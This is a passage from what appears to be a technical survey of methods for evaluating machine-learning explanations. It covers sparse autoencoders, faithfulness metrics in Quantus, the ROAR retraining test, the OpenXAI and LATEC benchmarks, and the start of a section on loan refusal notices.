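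Other groups have rebuilt the method, according to a joint review on Neuronpedia. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied cross-layer transcoders to the mechanism GPT-2 uses to compare numbers, which researchers had already studied by other means. Goodfire concluded that the transcoders find interesting structure but may divide up a mechanism differently from other approaches. If so, a graph can help predict the effects of interventions without showing the model's own units of calculation.

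### Simple and random baselines

MIB's results are a serious challenge to sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders' features did worse than single neurons on all three concepts in the table, although the same procedure selected the relevant features and neurons. Mueller and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, AxBench, had found that sparse autoencoders performed poorly compared with simple ways of steering a model's output.

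MIB tests only concepts that researchers chose in advance, while people often use sparse autoencoders to discover concepts they hadn't thought of. Mueller and colleagues limit their conclusion to known concepts. Even so, the country a city is in is a familiar concept, and a good general-purpose set of features ought to make it easier to find than single neurons do.

A second challenge resembles the randomisation test for saliency maps. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained models. Even a random network responds differently to different words, so a feature can match a word or topic without the network having learned anything about it. A convincing label is therefore evidence only that an explanation is plausible. Hanna and colleagues cite this work and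 call the evaluation of such labels an open question.

Interventions are the best answer to this criticism. A random network hasn't learned that Austin is the capital of Texas, so changing its features couldn't reliably switch its output from one correct capital to another. But this answer applies only to features that someone has tested with interventions, and most features in a published dictionary have only a label.

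SAELens now includes a known-answer test called SynthSAEBench, which mixes about 16,000 artificial features into synthetic activations and checks how well a sparse autoencoder recovers them. The test can show that a training method fails even when there are true features to find, but not that real language models are built from features of this kind.

### Models the tools support

TransformerLens now supports more than 9,000 open models from over 50 families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek. Its support for Mamba models, which mostly don't use attention, is experimental. Most other language models on Hugging Face work with nnsight. In May 2026, Neuronpedia listed open sparse autoencoders for models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, gpt-oss and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

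circuit-tracer's range is narrower because it needs a trained transcoder for every MLP. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the page for a package built from a copy of the project, lists Gemma 2 (2B), Gemma 3 (270 million to 27 billion weights), Llama 3.2 (1B), Qwen 3 (0.6B to 14B) and gpt-oss (20B). Version 0.5.0, from April 2026, added transcoders for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Loading a model doesn't guarantee a readable graph, however. When support for Gemma 3 arrived in January, users could draw graphs only for the 270-million-weight models and some of the 1B ones, because the other transcoders came without the example texts that people need to label features.

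## Quantus and the scoring of faithfulness

Changing a model's internal features so that it outputs Sacramento instead of Austin tests one claim about one prompt. To compare explanation methods over thousands of predictions, researchers use metrics, formulas that turn each explanation into a number. Anna Hedström and colleagues built Quantus, an open toolkit of these metrics, mainly for neural networks. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, count more than 30 metrics in it. Several are meant to measure faithfulness, but they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

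### From an explanation to a score

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, write any metric of this kind as

score = Ψ(Φ, x, f, ŷ; τ)

f is the model, x is the input, ŷ is the output to explain, Φ is the explanation method, and τ stands for the metric's settings. The user supplies these and gets one number per explanation, which most studies then average over many inputs. Some metrics need only the finished explanation. Others run the explanation method again, for example on slightly altered copies of the input. The settings include what replaces a deleted pixel and how many features to delete at once.

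Quantus divides its metrics into six groups, which *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) also uses to sort evaluations of explanations.

| Group | What the metrics check |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the scores match how the model's output responds to changes |
| Robustness | Whether the explanation stays similar when the input barely changes |
| Localisation | Whether high scores fall on the part of the image that people marked |
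| Complexity | Whether a few features hold most of the attribution |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation changes when the model's parameters become random |
| Axiomatic | Whether the explanation obeys a formal rule, such as completeness |

An explanation can score well in one group of metrics and poorly in another. If a network recognizes wolves by the snow around them, a faithful explanation highlights the snow and gets a poor localisation score.

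### Three families of faithfulness metrics

Shanklin and colleagues sort eight faithfulness metrics into three families. In the first, the attribution scores should predict how the output changes. Infidelity belongs here, and so does faithfulness correlation:

Corr( f(x) − f(x without S), sum of φj for j in S )

S is a randomly chosen set of n features, and the correlation runs over many such sets. With n = 1 this is the faithfulness metric in AIX360. In the second family, which includes comprehensiveness, disturbing the features that the explanation ranks highest should change the output. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) does this in steps:

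AOPC = 1 / (L + 1) · Σ ( f(x) − f(x without the top k features) ), for k = 1 to L

In the third family, which includes sufficiency, keeping those features should preserve the output. The insertion score starts from an empty input and restores the features in order of importance:

insertion = average of f(x with only the top k features)

The next table shows the results of these formulas for the lender's applicant, with missing features set to zero and k from 1 to 3. Higher values are better in every column.

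| Explanation (x1, x2, x3) | Correlation, n = 1 | Correlation, n = 2 | AOPC | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of deleting one feature (0.2, 0, 0.5) | 1.00 | −0.68 | 0.675 | 1.17 |
| Effects of adding one feature (1, 0.8, 0.5) | −0.68 | 1.00 | 0.675 | 1.17 |
| Shapley values (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 1.33 |
| Gradient (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 1.33 |

Changing n from 1 to 2 swaps the best and worst explanations. The model has only three features, so deleting two leaves one, and the result depends on what that feature contributes by itself. The effects of adding features measure this same contribution.

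AOPC and insertion also rank the explanations differently. Shapley values and the gradient both rank the features x1, x3, x2. Keeping the first two reproduces the full score of 1.5, so this order does best on insertion. It does worse than the other two explanations on AOPC, because the second income record makes up for most of the loss when x1 is removed first.

None of these columns distinguishes the Shapley values from the gradient, although one gives the second income record 0.4 and the other gives it 0. AOPC and insertion use only the order of the features, and the two methods' scores are perfectly correlated. Infidelity does distinguish them. With single deletions, it is 0.11 for the Shapley values and 0.21 for the gradient.

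### One metric in four programs

The same metric can give very different numbers in different toolkits. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, reviewed the software available in late 2022 and found 17 toolkits with 86 metrics. Of the metrics, 52 could score heatmaps and 51 feature importance, but only two could score decision trees or rules. Quantus covered six of the twelve properties of a good explanation that Nauta and colleagues had proposed, more than any other toolkit. Five of the twelve properties had no metric in any toolkit.

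More toolkits included infidelity than any other metric. Le and colleagues explained a network's prediction for one handwritten digit from MNIST with integrated gradients, saliency and GradientShap, which averages gradients using randomly chosen reference inputs. They scored the three explanations with infidelity's original code and with three toolkits, all at their default settings.

| Program | Integrated gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
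|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

All four programs rank the methods in the same order, but the values differ by factors of thousands. Le and colleagues attribute this to different default perturbations. Because infidelity squares its errors, its value depends strongly on the size of the perturbations. For a linear model, perturbations 100 times as large make infidelity 10,000 times as large.

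Size alone probably doesn't explain the differences in the table, because it would multiply all three values by roughly the same factor. But Quantus's value is about 20,000 times the original for integrated gradients and more than 500,000 times for saliency. GradientShap's value is also close to that of integrated gradients in Quantus but close to that of saliency in Captum.

The agreement on how the methods rank is weak evidence because the test used one image, three methods and one reported value per combination. In Quantus, the top two methods' scores differ by only 3%, and another draw of random perturbations might have reversed their order. The toolkits may also have changed their defaults since 2022. Le and colleagues advise comparing scores only within one toolkit and reporting its version and settings with every score.

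### Removing features and training again

All the metrics so far run the model on inputs with missing features, which may look like nothing in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to deal with this:

1. Explain the model's prediction for every image in the training and test sets.
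2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest scores by the average colour. Repeat with different shares of the pixels, from 10% to 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method.

The new network is trained on images with grey pixels, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 76.68% accurate on intact images. Its accuracy fell to about 0.5% when Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

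They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the informative features.

The drawback of this improvement is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the method explained. If the lender's two income records always agree and its model uses only the first, an explanation that credits only x1 is correct. But a model retrained without x1 can learn to use x2 instead, so ROAR gives the explanation no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, which is one reason they test several levels of removal. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as measuring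 how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than how well it explains a particular model.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a two-feature example in which a faithful explanation scores worse than one that ignores the model. Suppose the right answer is always x1, but half of a group of models rely on x2 by mistake. A faithful explanation identifies x2 for those models. Removing x2 leaves x1 in the data, so the retrained model does well and the explanation scores badly. A method that always identifies x1, without examining the model, gets a perfect score.

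Something similar happens with real images. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image, so the blurring couldn't add information about the model. It still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second smoothing method improved it in 74. The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. A network retrained on bird photographs with half the pixels missing was 71% accurate if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% accurate if they formed one random rectangle.

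This casts some doubt on ROAR's best-known result. Hooker and colleagues found that the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random scores, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradients, did far better. They also noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects. Part of the advantage may therefore come from removing pixels in solid patches.

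### A retraining test on student data

ROAR is easier to interpret on a table with a few named columns, where there are no neighbouring pixels to blur together and retraining takes little compute. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, trained XGBoost on 13 features to predict whether a student's answer to a question was correct. Twelve are known before the student answers, and the other is the student's response time. They ranked the features with TreeSHAP, removed the top ones, retrained the model and measured its AUC on students it had not seen.

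The comparison covered TreeSHAP, random removal and two simpler rankings. Split gain adds up how much each feature improves the trees during training, and permutation importance measures how much worse the model predicts when a feature's values are shuffled. The table shows the AUC for the larger dataset, which has about 2.6 million answers. The AUC was 0.777 with all 13 features and 0.771 without the response time. A lower AUC after a removal is evidence for the ranking.

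| Features removed | TreeSHAP | Split gain | Permutation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

TreeSHAP beat random removal every time, but so did the simpler rankings on this dataset, and permutation importance was clearly ahead at seven features. Padi and colleagues conclude that any reasonable ranking passes this test, so passing it isn't evidence for Shapley values in particular. They also point out that the test covers only the ranking for the whole model, so the explanation of one student's prediction could still be wrong.

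The test also exposed a mistake in the data. An early version of the skill-difficulty feature let the trees work out the current answer during training. TreeSHAP gave this feature 36% of the total importance, the removal test failed, and the model did poorly on new students. After Padi and colleagues corrected the feature, the test passed. The early explanation was probably faithful, since the trees had learned to rely on the leaked answers. A failed retraining test can therefore indicate a problem with the model as well as with the explanation.

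### Testing the metrics themselves

When metrics disagree, users need to know which to trust. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested metrics in the way psychologists test whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and used four methods to explain its predictions for 10,000 images. As a control, they added an edge detector, whose output does not depend on the network.

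They first checked whether a metric ranked the methods in the same order on every image. Krippendorff's α measures this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means the orders look random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which the metric had consistently ranked low. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to its quality on the next image. The low values don't quite prove that the metrics are at fault, because one method may truly be more faithful on some images and another on others.

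The average scores also depended on how pixels were deleted. Gradient times input came first on AOPC when the average colour replaced deleted pixels, and SHAP came first when random colours did. Deleting the least important pixels first, which should leave the output almost unchanged, nearly reversed the order and put the edge detector among the best. The edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting those with the average colour removes little that the network uses. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested only one model, so their results show that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

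*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), by Chun Sik Chan and colleagues, scores metrics by a quantity called diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = P( the metric gives u a better score than v, when u is more faithful than v )

Since nobody knows which of two ordinary explanations is more faithful, Chan and colleagues test a faithfulness metric by how often it ranks explanations from real methods above random ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports average scores on this test, for text classifiers, of 0.394 for a normalized form of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for the matching form of sufficiency. A coin toss without ties would score 0.5. Versions that account for the size of each attribution raised the scores to 0.529 and 0.462, which are still close to chance.

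These low values may partly reflect the test's assumption that explanations from real methods are better than random ones. Hooker and colleagues' results suggest that some may be no better, in which case a good metric should not score them higher. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by editing language models so that researchers have better grounds for deciding which of two written explanations is faithful.

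Hedström and colleagues argue that without known correct explanations, nobody can establish that a metric measures faithfulness. Their program, MetaQuantus, therefore checks only how a metric's score responds to changes in the input or the model's parameters. The score should hardly move when a change is too slight to alter the prediction, and should move a lot when the change is drastic. These checks can rule out erratic metrics and help choose a metric's settings, but a metric could pass both and still consistently measure something other than faithfulness.

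*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) presents a measure that evaluates an explanation by comparing it with its inverse. The measure works with many of the metrics in Quantus. Schiller and colleagues applied reliability checks to eight metrics for a newer kind of attribution that shows which features make a model uncertain. Most of the metrics ranked the methods consistently from one sample to the next, unlike those in Tomsett and colleagues' study. Schiller and colleagues still conclude that no single metric is enough.

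### Why metrics disagree

Reliability checks assume that a metric has a fixed target and ask how steadily it hits it. Shanklin and colleagues think the targets themselves differ. They describe each metric as a combination of three choices:

faithfulness = A[ ℓ(ω) ]

ω is a comparison between the original input and an altered one, ℓ assesses the model's outputs for the two, and A combines the assessments into one number.

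| Metric | Comparison | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Subtract a random perturbation | Squared error of the predicted drop, with a minus sign | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Remove n random features | Actual drop, paired with the sum of the scores | Correlation |
| AOPC | Remove the top k features | Actual drop | Average |
| Insertion | Keep only the top k features | Output that remains | Average |

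On this view, each combination tests a different claim about the model. The four programs in Le and colleagues' test fit this description well. They share the name "infidelity", but their default perturbations differ, so each makes a different comparison and computes a different quantity.

Shanklin and colleagues reject two other readings of the disagreement. They argue that the metrics do not reflect rival ideas of faithfulness, like those people hold about fairness, because all eight judge an explanation by the same standard, the model's outputs for the original and altered inputs. They also deny that the metrics are imperfect measurements of the same quantity. Their scheme reproduces each metric's ranking exactly, so they attribute the differences to what the metrics define, not to how well anyone computes them.

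The reply to the first reading is weaker than it seems, because the scheme covers only metrics that use the model's outputs in this way. It excludes both ROAR, which changes the model, and tests of the steps inside a network. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe those steps does hold a rival idea of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to feature attributions and selected sets of features, and they accept that more than one reading may be true.

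The reply to the second reading also needs more support. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column and an electrical one measures a resistance, yet both indicate temperature, and an exact description of each wouldn't show otherwise. The lender's example is better support because it involves no sampling or noise, yet changing n from 1 to 2 reverses the order of two explanations. Anyone who calls this measurement error has to say what the single true quantity is, and the explanation (0.2, 0, 0.5) doesn't settle that by itself. Its scores are exactly right for single deletions, but their sum is far off as a prediction of the effect of deleting both income records.

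A user of Quantus therefore has to decide what an explanation means before choosing a metric and its settings. The scheme of Shanklin and colleagues makes this decision explicit but leaves it to the user. They argue that the decision must be based on how the explanation will be used, and they work through one example, the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse.

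## OpenXAI and comparisons of methods on the same models

LIME, SHAP and gradient methods often give different lists of important features for the same prediction. Several research groups have run large-scale comparisons to find out which methods to trust. No method is consistently best, and the ranking in each comparison depends heavily on the criteria its tests use.

### How often explanations disagree

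In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) asked data scientists what they would count as a disagreement between two explanations. They used the answers to build six measures, four of which use only the k features with the largest scores. The table gives all six measures, with k = 2, for two explanations of the lender's applicant at (1, 0.8, 1). One explanation is the effect of deleting each feature alone, (0.2, 0, 0.5), and the other is the Shapley values, (0.6, 0.4, 0.5).

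| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations include | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two full rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
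| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both put in the same order | 0.67 |

The two explanations agree completely on two measures and not at all on two others. The Shapley values and the gradient, (1, 0, 0.5), would score 1 on all six measures because they rank the features identically.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on two tabular datasets, a dataset of news sentences and a dataset of images. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. The researchers ran the sampling-based methods with enough samples for the results to settle, so the variation between runs that affects SHAP can't account for most of the disagreement.

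On COMPAS, a set of defendants' records with seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for text, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 highest-scored words. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but they scored only a small number of patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score every pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

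Some of the disagreement comes from how the methods are defined. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two normally measure contributions, so both pairs can be correct even when they disagree.

Tessa Han and colleagues later made a similar point about all six methods, in work that Krishna and colleagues summarize. Each method fits a linear approximation to the model, but they differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

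### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, five pairs of explanations for predictions on COMPAS. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so the answers can't show how common disagreement is. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0%.

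The participants' reasons had little to do with the model being explained. About a third cited a method's theory or how recently it was published, and 23% said that LIME or SHAP was better for tabular data. Another 32% judged plausibility, choosing the explanation that matched their intuition. One participant, for example, thought it unlikely that every feature had pushed the prediction in the same direction.

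Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or good documentation, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two proposed measuring which explanation matched the model more closely.

### OpenXAI's two tests of faithfulness

OpenXAI is an open library and benchmark for making that measurement on tabular data. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes eight datasets, seven of them real, on subjects such as credit, income, reoffending and heart disease. Each comes with a trained logistic regression and neural network, for a total of 16 models. The library compares the same six methods as the disagreement study and adds random scores as a control.

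The paper gives the number of metrics as 11 in most places but 22 in one, perhaps because each of the 11 can also be compared between groups such as men and women. Eight of the 11 measure faithfulness and three measure stability.

Six of the faithfulness metrics are the agreement measures described above, but here they compare an explanation with an answer key. For a logistic regression, the key is the model's own coefficients. The other two metrics change the input instead:

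PGI = average of | f(x) − f(x with the top features changed) |

PGU = average of | f(x) − f(x with the other features changed) |

PGI stands for "prediction gap on important features" and PGU for "prediction gap on unimportant features". Each measures how much the model's prediction changes when the program adds a little random noise to those features. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

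The table shows results for logistic regressions on two datasets, home equity loans (HELOC) and Adult Income. "Match" is feature agreement with the coefficients.

| Method | HELOC: match | HELOC: PGI | Income: match | Income: PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.999 | 0.124 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.999 | 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 1.000 | 0.124 |
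| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 | 0.924 | 0.126 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.046 | 0.359 | 0.062 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 | 0.363 | 0.062 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.039 | 0.188 | 0.043 |

On these figures, SHAP is only slightly better than random scores. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME had the highest PGI, averaged over all datasets and both kinds of model. Agarwal and colleagues also found that some methods were less faithful for one sex than for the other, most clearly for SHAP and gradient times input on the income data.

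### Are coefficients a fair answer key?

A logistic regression adds up its features, each times a coefficient β, and converts the total into a probability. Its gradient is

∂f/∂xj = f(x) · (1 − f(x)) · βj

The factor in front of βj is the same for every feature, so the gradient ranks the features in the same order as the coefficients. SmoothGrad averages such gradients and gives the same order. OpenXAI's settings for integrated gradients leave out the final multiplication by the change in each feature, so the method returns an average gradient, which also follows the coefficients. The perfect scores confirm that the code works, but any method that returns gradients would get them.

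SHAP measures something different, because it multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its reference value. Suppose the lender used the score "income + 0.5 · repayment history" and the average applicant had a value of 0.5 for both features. An applicant with 0.5 for income and 1 for repayment history scores 1.0, while the average applicant scores 0.75.

| | Income | Repayment history |
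|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value | 0 | 0.25 |

This applicant's income is average, so the whole lead comes from repayment history, and SHAP correctly attributes all of it to that feature. In an answer key based on coefficients, income would rank first and SHAP's answer would be scored as wrong. The key is also the same for every applicant, so an explanation could score perfectly without using any information about the applicant. Coefficients also depend on units. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would make its coefficient a thousand times larger without changing the model's decisions.

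SHAP's low scores are more likely to come from how it defines a feature's importance than from using too few samples. Gradient times input involves no sampling, and it did about as badly on the loan data. The two methods should rank the features of a logistic regression in nearly the same order when the reference values are zeros.

PGI also favours methods that report slopes, because it adds small noise to the inputs of a weighted sum, so it is not an independent check on this result. Chen and colleagues' test on LendingClub borrowers had the opposite bias. It replaced features with their averages, which favoured interventional SHAP values. OpenXAI therefore gives good evidence about which method shows the effect of a small change, but it can't show that SHAP incorrectly explains why an applicant scored above average.

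Real datasets don't show which features a neural network actually relies on, so OpenXAI also generates a synthetic dataset. Agarwal and colleagues explain why earlier attempts were unreliable. If the labels depend on features A and B, but C and D carry the same information, an accurate model may use C and D, and a correct explanation of that model would get a lower score. Their generator produces well-separated clusters in which the features are independent, and gives each cluster its own set of influential features. They argue that any accurate model must then use those features, but their formal proof covers only a model with the highest possible accuracy, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

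### A benchmark whose rankings changed

OpenXAI's results changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, published in 2022, the plain gradient had a sign agreement of 0.02 for a logistic regression on heart-disease data, compared with 0.93 for LIME. In the revised version, gradients have perfect or nearly perfect sign agreement on every dataset.

The gradient's low score could be accounted for if the program explained whichever class the model predicted, rather than always "disease". A feature that raises the probability of "disease" lowers the probability of "no disease" by the same amount, so every sign in the gradient would be reversed for the people predicted to be healthy, who were probably the great majority.

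The stability results changed too. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on most datasets in 2022, but in the revised results its stability is close to that of random scores. The metrics divide the relative change in an explanation by the relative change in the input or output, so lower values mean more stable explanations. For the logistic regression on synthetic data, the logarithm of the input-based metric is 1.17 for integrated gradients, 2.49 for the gradient, 9.10 for LIME, 9.35 for SHAP, 9.69 for SmoothGrad and 11.58 for random scores.

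The methods with poor scores all draw random numbers, whereas integrated gradients, the gradient and gradient times input do not. When the input barely changes, even slight sampling noise looks like a large reaction to that change. The scores may therefore depend more on the number of samples than on the methods themselves. Agarwal and colleagues limit the finding to their chosen settings.

### LATEC and the effect of data type

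Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison, called LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics on three types of data: images, three-dimensional medical volumes, and point clouds, which describe the surface of an object as a list of points. For each type, they used three datasets and three network designs. In total they tested 7,560 combinations and published about 327,000 attribution maps.

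The LATEC paper objects to the usual practice of averaging scores over a few metrics, as in the earlier benchmark M4, because metrics use different scales and one extreme value can decide an average. LATEC instead takes the median score for each combination of model and dataset, averages the medians, and ranks the methods separately on each metric.

The table gives each method's average rank across the 11 faithfulness metrics, calculated from these published rankings. Expected Gradients is another name for GradientShap, and DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over many reference inputs. A method ranked at random would average 9 for images and volumes and 7.5 for point clouds, where only 14 methods were ranked.

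| Method | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Expected Gradients | about 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Input times gradient | 7.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Integrated gradients | about 8.7 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Gradient | 10.7 | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

LIME ranked last on images and first on point clouds. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches instead of pixels, and Klein and colleagues found that the results depended strongly on how well the patches suited the picture. They advise against using either method on data with very many features.

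Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice and describe it as consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. Their results support this for images, but its average faithfulness rank on point clouds is slightly worse than chance. The three methods related to Shapley values performed very differently on images, so a good result for one is not a reason to trust another with "SHAP" in its name.

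Rankings usually carried over between datasets and network designs of the same data type, but less well between metrics. One attention-based method ranked first of 17 on three of the faithfulness metrics for images and last on sufficiency. For four methods, including DeepLIFT and input times gradient, the metrics agreed clearly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines disagreement between metrics for tabular classifiers.

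Two features of the design limit what LATEC can establish. Klein and colleagues chose each method's settings partly by looking at the maps, which may favour settings that produce plausible pictures. They also compared the methods only with each other, without random scores or known answers as a control, so even the top-ranked method might not be very faithful.

### A trust score with its scale reversed

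A recent study shows how easily a ranking can go wrong. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, used SHAP and LIME to explain models that predict the severity of malnutrition in Madagascar's regions. They had 253 records with 83 features, and trained a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network, each in an ordinary version and one restrained from fitting the data too closely. On 30 test cases, they gave every pair of model and explanation method a "Trust Score", the average of stability and fidelity. For fidelity they used

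fidelity = 1 − | f(x) − f(x without the top features) | / | f(x) |

with each removed feature set to its average. They read a value near 1 as a sign that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. But the formula gives 1 when the prediction doesn't move at all, so an explanation that picks useless features gets the best score.

The table converts their fidelity values back into the average change in the model's output after removing the top three features. A larger change is stronger evidence that the explanation identified features the model uses.

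| Model | Change: SHAP | Change: LIME | Trust Score: SHAP | Trust Score: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 14.2% | 12.5% | 0.850 | 0.756 |
| XGBoost | 38.0% | 37.8% | 0.799 | 0.640 |
| Neural network | 16.1% | 1.6% | 0.729 | 0.812 |
| Random forest, restrained | 12.6% | 11.7% | 0.871 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost, restrained | 28.5% | 27.9% | 0.836 | 0.687 |
| Neural network, restrained | 5.3% | 2.3% | 0.807 | 0.835 |

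Replacing SHAP's top three features with their averages changed the output more than replacing LIME's on all six models, and ten times as much on the ordinary neural network. Yet LIME has the higher Trust Score on both neural networks. If the reversed fidelity scale is corrected, SHAP scores higher on all six models, though only narrowly on the restrained network. The test still favours SHAP somewhat, because replacing features with their averages resembles how SHAP works.

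The correction also changes the meaning of the XGBoost results. Removing three features changed the ordinary model's output by 38%, and removing 82 changed it by the same amount. Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that the metric had stopped working because the model was overconfident. A simpler reading is that the first three features accounted for almost all of the effect and that both methods had identified them.

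SHAP's stability score of 0.978 on that model has a different problem. For some cases, the program returned zero for every feature. Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant so that they could still compare these explanations, but any two of them are identical and so count as perfectly stable. The researchers take the zeros to mean that the model was already certain. But SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so zeros for every feature are correct only if the two are equal, and a software fault is at least as likely as the researchers' explanation.

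### Rankings across studies

| Comparison | Test | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, logistic regressions | Match with the coefficients | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients without the last step | SHAP, gradient times input |
| Agarwal and colleagues, all models | Small noise on the top features | Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | Not reported as an overall average |
| Chen and colleagues, loans | Top features replaced with averages | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
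| Lee and colleagues, conflicting networks | Match with specified answers | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP |
| Klein and colleagues, images | 11 faithfulness metrics | DeepLIFT SHAP | LIME |
| Klein and colleagues, volumes | The same | Input times gradient | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Klein and colleagues, point clouds | The same | LIME | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Ralinirina and colleagues, scale corrected | Top features replaced with averages | SHAP | LIME |

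Layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit backwards through a network by fixed rules.

The most consistent result across these studies is LIME's low stability, a property separate from faithfulness. LIME was among the least stable methods in OpenXAI's revised results and on all three of LATEC's data types. In the Madagascar study, it was less stable than SHAP on the tree-based models, but not on the ordinary neural network.

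Methods tend to do well on faithfulness tests that resemble their own definitions. Methods that output slopes score best when the test adds small noise, and SHAP scores best when the test replaces features with averages. LIME and KernelSHAP also tend to do worse as the number of features grows.

A ranking of explanation methods tested on photographs is therefore a poor guide for a lender whose data is a table of 20 features. The lender can instead compare methods on its own model. OpenXAI accepts new datasets and methods, and *BEExAI* (2024) is another open Python library for comparing methods.

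## Explanations of refused loans

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and those reasons must be accurate. A lender that gives an unfaithful explanation of its model can therefore break the law. The letter that gives the reasons, called an adverse action notice, usually names at most four, so a lender whose model has hundreds of features must reduce them to a few reasons.

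### What the notice must contain

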